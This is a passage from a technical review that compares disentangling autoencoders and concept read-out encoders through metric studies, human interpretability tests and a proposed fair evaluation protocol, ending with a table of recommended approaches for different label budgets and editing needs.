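The models' rankings also changed, with the β-VAE having the lowest modularity of the five on dSprites (0.087) but the highest on the tables (0.132). Roy and colleagues explain that its few active dimensions had narrow roles on the tables. A component can therefore look specialised while doing very little, which is another reason to report the size of the intended effect.

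Averaged over the five models, modularity was 0.125 on dSprites and 0.092 on the tables, a drop of 26%, although the paper's abstract gives a drop of about 50%. Even these low values are largely due to chance, since modularity over all 75 models averaged 0.099 with meaningful groups of features and 0.080 when the researchers assigned features to groups at random.

One likely cause is that age, education and occupation are correlated, whereas the factors of dSprites are independent. A simpler explanation for the β-VAE's collapse may be an unsuitable β. The right value can depend on the size of the input, but Roy and colleagues used β = 4 both for tables with 11 to about 100 features and for images with 4,096 pixels. Because they tried no other values and used dSprites as the only image dataset, the study doesn't show that β-VAEs must fail on tables. Its results do show that users need to check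 settings and rankings from images on their own data.

Neither modularity nor MIG correlated significantly with how well a simple classifier could use the codes for a task. Specificity, which measures how selective the dimensions are, correlated at 0.46 with the classifier's area under the ROC curve. But this figure pools models from different datasets, so it may partly reflect which tasks were easier.

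### Tests with people

Few studies have asked people to name or use the dimensions of an autoencoder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough. Participants saw a starting image and a target, and adjusted sliders, one per latent dimension, until the two images matched closely enough. People who understand the sliders should finish faster than people who have to try them at random.

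Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people online for tests on dSprites and on curves made from a line and a wave, and 105 for tests on handwritten digits, with 15 people for each version of the test. They also interviewed 3 students as they did the dSprites and curve tests, and 10 as they did the digit tests. The table shows the average share of targets that the online participants matched with five sliders.

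| Model | dSprites | Curves | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| InfoGAN (a generator without a decoder loss) | – | – | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors as sliders | 75% | 83% | – |

On dSprites and the curves, the models rank in the same order as they do on DCI and MIG, so those scores capture something that helps people. On the digits, the ordinary VAE was hardly better than a plain autoencoder, while the model with labels did best. Part of its advantage came from a control that let participants choose the digit directly.

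The students could also type a name for each slider. On average, only 20% could name any dimension of the plain autoencoder, while all named at least one dimension of each β-TCVAE. In the version with labels, they called the digit control "number", "digit" or "class", and several independently described another slider as rotation or skew. In the version without labels, students named one slider "thickness", "closedness" and "2-0". Agreement between people who can't see one another's answers is good evidence for a name, though only five students worked with each five-slider model.

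A more familiar test worked poorly. Other participants saw traversals or example images for one dimension and guessed whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. On the curves, people who saw example images were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder but only 65% for the true factors. The interviews suggest that people matched pictures without working out what the dimension meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge, because a rotation near zero looks the same as one near a full turn. Correctly predicting a component's value therefore doesn't show that someone understands it.

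The slider test results exclude participants who matched none of the digits, which removed more people from the harder models. Only 42% remained for the plain autoencoder with ten sliders, compared with 88% for the labelled model of the same size. The test would also be impractical with dozens of sliders, so larger codes would need grouped controls.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tested a design closer to read-out encoders. Their model has a shared pretrained encoder, a small network for each concept and a decoder, but learns the concepts without concept labels. Seventy-two people each answered 18 questions in which they had to find the image that didn't belong in a set, choose an image to complete a set, or name the concept that the images shared. Their accuracy was up to 25% higher than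 with BotCL, an earlier model, for finding the odd image and up to 64% higher for completing the set. The names they gave the concepts were also more similar.

These questions test whether the images that activate a component have something recognisable in common. Participants didn't see what happened when someone changed the component, so the study supports using the names to describe what the model detects, but not to label editing controls.

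## Comparing read-out encoders with standard disentangling autoencoders

A read-out encoder gives its concept a known place in the code and as many dimensions as the concept needs. Labels can also shape the component during training, so two concepts can stay correlated, like "apple" and "red" in an example from *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026). A β-VAE does none of this by itself, but someone with the same labels could use them to pick the best of many β-VAEs and match its dimensions to concepts, which might work equally well. To show that read-out encoders are worth having, a study has to compare them with a standard model whose user had the same labels. It also has to test edited outputs, because a component can predict its concept well and still be useless for changing that concept in the output. Published comparisons only partly meet these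 requirements.

### The multi-encoder VAE for cell images

Biologists photograph cells to see how treatments change them, but a cell also looks different when it lies at another angle. Ternes, Dane and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-encoder variational autoencoder controls multiple transformational features in single-cell image analysis*, found that ordinary VAEs trained on such photographs mainly encoded properties like the angle. Their multi-encoder VAE has one encoder for each property that the user wants to ignore. In the main tests, these were rotation, polar orientation (the direction in which the stain is off-centre), and size and shape. Training works as follows:

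1. Make a corrected image x′. Software turns the cell so that its long axis points in a standard direction, flips or turns it so that the stain leans the same way in every image, and maps its outline onto a circle.
2. Give each encoder a copy of x′ with one property randomised. The rotation encoder, for example, receives x′ at a random angle.
3. Multiply the encoders' codes coordinate by coordinate.
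4. Decode the product and compare the result with x′.

The loss combines the reconstruction error with the average of the encoders' KL terms. Since x′ doesn't depend on the random angle, encoding the angle can't improve the reconstruction. Ternes and colleagues chose multiplication to emphasise information the encoders share, but multiplying alone doesn't remove the angle. If the rotation encoder's output varies between 1.9 and 2.1 as the cell turns, and another encoder outputs 3, the product still varies between 5.7 and 6.3. The corrected target discourages this variation.

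Every model used the same encoder and decoder blocks and the same code size (64 dimensions for images with one stain, 512 for images with 23). The baselines included a standard VAE, a β-VAE, a conditional VAE whose decoder received the angle, orientation and size as numbers, and a single-encoder VAE trained to turn a randomly transformed image into the corrected one. Ternes and colleagues also tried a denoising autoencoder and 58 hand-designed measurements.

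They first looked for the latent dimension most strongly correlated with each unwanted property. They then clustered the codes with k-means and checked whether each cluster held cells from a single treatment. On 15,898 cells from two treatments, the standard VAE, β-VAE and conditional VAE all had dimensions that correlated strongly with rotation or polar orientation. The multi-encoder VAE had no such dimensions and separated the treatments best. The single-encoder VAE with corrected outputs also removed both correlations, but its reconstructions were poor.

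Ternes and colleagues also used the new code to find that the stained protein lay along the membrane in untreated cells but gathered beside the nucleus in treated cells. They turned this difference into a simple measurement that separated the treatments better than cell size or average brightness did, but less well than the full code.

The larger test sorted 73,134 cells from six treatments into 12 clusters. Average purity was 0.59 (standard deviation 0.15) for the multi-encoder VAE and 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03) for the standard VAE. The 0.04 is impossible under the paper's definition of purity, which is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common treatment. With six treatments, that share is at least 1/6, or about 0.17. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

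The study also doesn't isolate the effect of having several encoders. The standard VAE and β-VAE never trained on corrected images. The multi-encoder VAE had about three times as many encoder weights, and each of its encoders received images in which the other unwanted properties were already standardised. The baselines don't include an obvious control, an ordinary VAE that both receives and reconstructs x′. This control would test Ternes and colleagues' argument that parallel encoders can preserve details that one of the corrections distorts.

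The main limitation for someone who wants named concepts is that each encoder is named for what it leaves out. The rotation encoder doesn't output the angle, and changing the code can't rotate the cell. The biological information is in 512 unnamed dimensions. To interpret them, Ternes and colleagues grouped dimensions that varied together into ten sets, looked at typical cells for each set, and correlated the sets with stain measurements and with protein activity from a separate experiment. One set varied with the size of the nucleus. The correlations with protein activity are based on only six treatments. A β-VAE's dimensions would also need to be interpreted and named after training.

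The user also has to know the unwanted properties in advance and be able to produce them by transforming an image. Which properties are unwanted depends on the question. Ternes and colleagues did not correct for size and shape in a second dataset, of 12,229 cells from tumour tissue, because both were biologically relevant there.

### Labels, pairs and hidden layers

Kazhdan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2021, with three kinds of model:

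- A concept bottleneck model with a separate output head for each concept, trained on concept labels. The heads share an encoder, as small read-outs from a shared code do, but there is no decoder.
- CME (concept-based model extraction), which predicts concepts from the hidden layer of a classifier that someone has already trained for another task.
- A weakly supervised VAE, trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. Boosted decision trees then predict each concept from its code.

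Kazhdan and colleagues also describe unsupervised VAEs, but none of their three experiments includes one, so the study doesn't show how read-outs compare with a β-VAE.

The first experiment varied the number of labelled images, using reduced versions of dSprites (36,864 images) and Shapes3D (14,000). The bottleneck model needed fewer labels than the VAE to reach a given accuracy, as expected of a model trained directly to predict concepts. But both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to exceed 60% average concept accuracy. Guessing would give about 15% on the five dSprites factors that vary. Locatello and colleagues got results that look much better with 100 to 1,000 labels, but they measured how well the code separated the factors, and their models also learned from all the unlabelled images.

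In the second experiment, CME had only 500 labelled images. Each classifier it started from had been trained on one of three dSprites tasks: naming the shape, deciding whether the shape was a heart, or deciding whether the object was either a heart or large, but not both. CME predicted the task labels well in all three cases. Its concept accuracy was lower for tasks that depended less on the concepts' exact values, because nothing in training makes a classifier keep information that its task doesn't need. Reading concepts from an existing network therefore works best when that network was trained on a task that requires them. An autoencoder has an advantage here because it needs most visible properties to reconstruct the image.

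That advantage is smaller for concepts that change few pixels, which Kazhdan and colleagues call quiet. In the third experiment, they made two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions, which were far apart in one version and adjacent in the other. When the positions were far apart, the VAE learned shape, scale and rotation much less well, while the bottleneck model was much less affected. In another test, they added a colour concept with two values. One was always green, and the other was purple, blue or turquoise, at distances of 1.73, 1.41 and 0.85 from green in RGB space. The choice of second colour strongly affected how well the models learned the concept. Kazhdan and colleagues warn that this could matter for fairness, since the reconstruction loss may give little weight to a concept only because its values look alike.

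They say only, in general terms, that these findings can guide the choice of method. The results suggest using a bottleneck model when most examples have labels, and CME when labels are few but a suitable classifier exists. A VAE trained on pairs makes sense when only pairs are available and the concepts are easy to see. None of the experiments changed a component and decoded the result, so they don't help in choosing a method for editing.

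### Purity with and without labels

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) did include unsupervised VAEs in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. They compared eight kinds of model, with five seeds each, using the oracle impurity score (OIS), a metric they introduced there. The bottleneck model's components were the purest. But concept whitening, which uses the same labels to align a network's internal axes with the concepts, was at least as impure as the unsupervised models, so labels alone don't explain the bottleneck model's purity.

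How weakly supervised VAEs compare with unsupervised ones depends on whether dimensions are scored singly or in sets. The single dimensions of the weakly supervised VAEs were less pure. These VAEs did better on a second score, which measures information about a concept across all the dimensions that seem unrelated to it, but their codes also predicted individual concepts less well.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the scores on a code they had built to leak. Each of five yes-or-no concepts had one number, between 0 and 0.05 for "no" and between 0.95 and 1 for "yes". In the clean version, the exact value within its range was random. In the leaky version, it fell into one of 16 narrow bands that encoded the other four concepts, so each number revealed all five. MIG was 99.93% for both versions and DCI disentanglement fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%, but OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6%.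 A coarse estimate of mutual information could easily miss this kind of leak. With 20 equal bins between 0 and 1, for example, all 16 bands for "no" fall into one bin.

### A comparison from 2026

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares read-outs with two disentangling VAEs, though the models output actions instead of reconstructed images. Its model, CCW-Net, reads one vector per concept from the last hidden layer of a trained network and computes the action from these vectors. Besides learning the labels, CCW-Net is trained with alignment losses that penalize any change in the action when an absent concept's vector is replaced, and that require the separate effects of the present concepts to add up to the right action.

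One task, flying behind another aircraft, had four concepts in two opposing pairs: lead or lag pursuit, and climb or dive. The other, a driving game, had the concepts left, right and straight. To measure each concept's effect, Rountree and colleagues took similar situations that differed in one concept, swapped their concept vectors and recorded how the action changed. The table gives the share of the effect that came from concepts that were present, with 95% intervals over ten seeds. CW-Net is an earlier read-out design with one number per concept, and the other models have 16-dimensional components.

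| Model | Flying: effect from present concepts (%) | Flying: DCI disentanglement | Flying: concept accuracy, pursuit / climb–dive (%) | Driving: effect from present concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 0.999 | 96.4 / 99.5 | 75.3 ± 3.8 |
| CCW-Net without alignment losses | 89.2 ± 7.5 | 0.999 | 96.4 / 99.5 | 63.5 ± 9.0 |
| CW-Net | 50.0 ± 6.2 | 0.998 | 91.2 / 98.2 | 33.1 ± 1.6 |
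| β-TCVAE | 46.2 ± 7.6 | 0.072 | 50.5 / 50.0 | 51.7 ± 8.8 |
| iVAE | 47.6 ± 2.4 | 1.000 | 52.5 / 49.1 | 37.3 ± 4.8 |
| Effect spread evenly | 50 | – | – | 33 |

CCW-Net does far better than both VAEs, but CW-Net doesn't, even though it also has a labelled output for each concept and predicts the concepts well. On the driving task, the interval for CCW-Net without its alignment losses overlaps the one for β-TCVAE. Separate labelled components therefore don't ensure that each concept drives the output, which is consistent with the result of removing scCBGM's covariance penalty. Rountree and colleagues also tested a smaller CCW-Net with an added placebo concept, which accounted for 98% of the effect without the alignment losses and 28% with them.

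The results for iVAE, a VAE whose prior depends on observed labels, are harder to interpret. Its DCI disentanglement and informativeness were both 1.000, yet its concept accuracy was no better than guessing between two options. The code probably held the concepts in different components from the ones used to test them. If information about climbing is in the component labelled "lead pursuit", the share in the table will be low however well the code separates the concepts. DCI doesn't depend on which component has which name. The low accuracy could therefore come from a failure to match components to concepts, which a few labels might fix. Rountree and colleagues conclude that disentanglement doesn't imply that concepts drive the output as they should, which may also be true.

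### Confounds

Differences in supervision are the most serious problem. A read-out model usually trains on labels that a β-VAE never gets, so comparing the two mostly measures the value of labels. Sometimes an encoder receives the label as an input, as in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025), where one of the two encoders does. A probe could then recover the label perfectly from that encoder's output even if the encoder had learned nothing from the image. Label quality matters too. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the flying labels wrong, concept accuracy hardly changed, but the share of the effect from present concepts fell from 97% to 72%.

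Read-out models also tend to be larger, and size affects purity. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank the layers of a bottleneck model, its components leaked more and predicted their concepts less accurately. Shrinking the concept encoder did more harm than shrinking the classifier after it. A model with a full encoder for each concept may therefore look purer simply because it has more weights. It usually also has a larger code, which makes reconstruction easier.

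The usual scores can be biased for or against read-out encoders. Scores for single dimensions put read-out encoders with larger components at a disadvantage. But the leaky code above scored nearly perfectly because it gave each concept its own number, as many read-out models do.

### A fair protocol

1. **Set one label budget.** Suppose it is 1,000 images. The read-out model uses them for training and for choosing its settings. The β-VAE trains without them, and its user spends the same 1,000 on choosing a run and matching its dimensions to concepts. The budget has to include the labels needed to compute scores. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that researchers often use as many as 10,000 labelled examples for this. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) deliberately selects every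 model with the true factors, to compare what the architectures can do at their best. That answers a different question, and it also uses different selection scores for different models.

2. **Separate the labels from the architecture.** This takes a third model, with a single encoder whose output is cut into equal blocks, as in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025). It should have the same label loss and separation penalty as the read-out model. If the read-out model beats it, separate encoders help. If it beats the β-VAE but ties with the read-out model, the gain came from the losses. To find out whether blocks help without labels, one can add the model from *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025), which penalizes dependence between groups of dimensions but not within them.

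3. **Match the sizes.** With three concepts and a residual of eight dimensions each, every model should have a 32-dimensional code. Matching the weights of three parallel encoders means making each layer of the single encoder about √3, or 1.7, times as wide, because the number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width.

4. **Give every method the same number of tuning runs.** *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) tried 500 values of β between 0 and 1 and got its best scores at 0.57 on Cars3D, 0.42 on Shapes3D and 0.56 on MPI3D. A β-VAE with a value copied from another dataset is a weak opponent.

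5. **Train at least ten seeds and show all of them.** If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.07, as MIG did for the β-VAE on dSprites, the difference between two ten-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.03. A gap of 0.02 then means little. Reporting only the best seed misleads users without labels, who seem to have no way of recognising it, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) also observes.

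6. **Match components to concepts in the same way for every model.** Barami and colleagues train a classifier to find which group of dimensions predicts each factor and penalize large groups, so that the search doesn't simply pick the whole code. For a read-out model, one should also report the result with its intended components, since their positions are part of what it promises. The scores should then compare whole components.

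7. **Report reconstruction error and the effects of edits.** A model can look well separated because it has dropped a quiet concept, which the reconstruction error of the whole image may barely reflect. Swap tests with separate classifiers for each concept can reveal this.

8. **Test on data without the training correlations.** Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of their training images a background colour that depended on the class. The resulting model predicted concepts as accurately as one trained on clean images and did better on the task during validation. On images without the coloured backgrounds, it still predicted the concepts well but did badly on the task, because its components had also encoded the background. Rankings can change too. The model in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) was among the top three for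 DCI disentanglement on data with correlated factors but only moderate on data with uncorrelated ones.

Repeating the comparison with 100 labels is also worthwhile. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) measures how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps when it has 100 labelled examples instead of 10,000. On Shapes3D, the paper's own latent code kept 89.0% and the next best kept 86.3%. The absolute accuracy should appear beside such a ratio, because a code that falls from 50% to 45% keeps a larger share of its accuracy than one that falls from 95% to 80%.

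### Two simple baselines

A plain autoencoder with a supervised probe shows how much of the task needs no special training at all. A linear probe can also guide edits. Let row i of a matrix W hold the probe's weights for concept i. The smallest shift in the code that raises the prediction for concept i by 1 and leaves the other predictions unchanged is

Δz = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹eᵢ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For the 45-degree code, the rows of W are (0.71, 0.71) for colour and (0.71, −0.71) for size. The shift for colour is therefore (0.71, 0.71), which changes the colour by exactly 1 and the size by 0. With labels and a linear code, an editor doesn't need separate components at all. Read-out encoders have to prove their worth on codes that mix concepts along curves, or on images where the decoder responds to a shift in ways the probe doesn't predict.

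Earlier work on language models gives some reason to expect this baseline to be strong. *From Isolation to Entanglement* cites studies in which simple supervised methods, such as probes, generally did better than sparse autoencoders at finding or changing one concept at a time.

The other baseline applies ICA to the same plain autoencoder. This combination gave better modularity on average than the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. It shows how much a better choice of axes can achieve without labels, though matching the axes to concepts still uses the label budget. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, training took about six hours on one GPU for each autoencoder setting, and both baselines can use the same trained autoencoder.

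### Choosing an approach

The choice depends on which labels are available, whether the user can train the autoencoder, and whether the outputs need editing. Editing makes the residual component more important. For example, *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses scCBGM's architecture with a different separation penalty and names only broad cell types and whether a cell comes from the ileum, part of the small intestine. The residual has to keep the donor's identity and the finer cell type, or an edited cell would no longer represent the same donor. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) notes that forcing correlated concepts to be independent makes the model worse.

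The table gives a starting point for each situation. Recommendations for editing are less certain because few studies have compared methods on edited outputs.

| Labels available | Can train the autoencoder? | Need to edit outputs? | Approach to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | β-TCVAE, or a plain autoencoder with ICA, with several seeds and names assigned by inspection |
| None, but known transformations to ignore | Yes | No | An ordinary VAE on corrected images, then the multi-encoder VAE if corrections distort details |
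| 100 to 1,000 examples | No | No | A supervised probe on the existing code |
| 100 to 1,000 examples | No | Yes | Shifts computed from a probe, then ICA if they have side effects |
| 100 to 1,000 examples | Yes | Yes | A disentangling autoencoder with a label loss on assigned dimensions |
| Pairs that share a known concept | No | Yes | The invertible interpretation network |
| Pairs that differ in few factors | Yes | Yes | Ada-GVAE for one-dimensional concepts, product manifold projection for larger ones |
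| Most examples | Yes | No | A concept bottleneck model with one head per concept |
| Most examples | No | Yes | The invertible interpretation network, with pairs made from the labels |
| Most examples | Yes | Yes | Read-out encoders with a residual component and a separation penalty, as in DIVA (without the penalty) or scCBGM |
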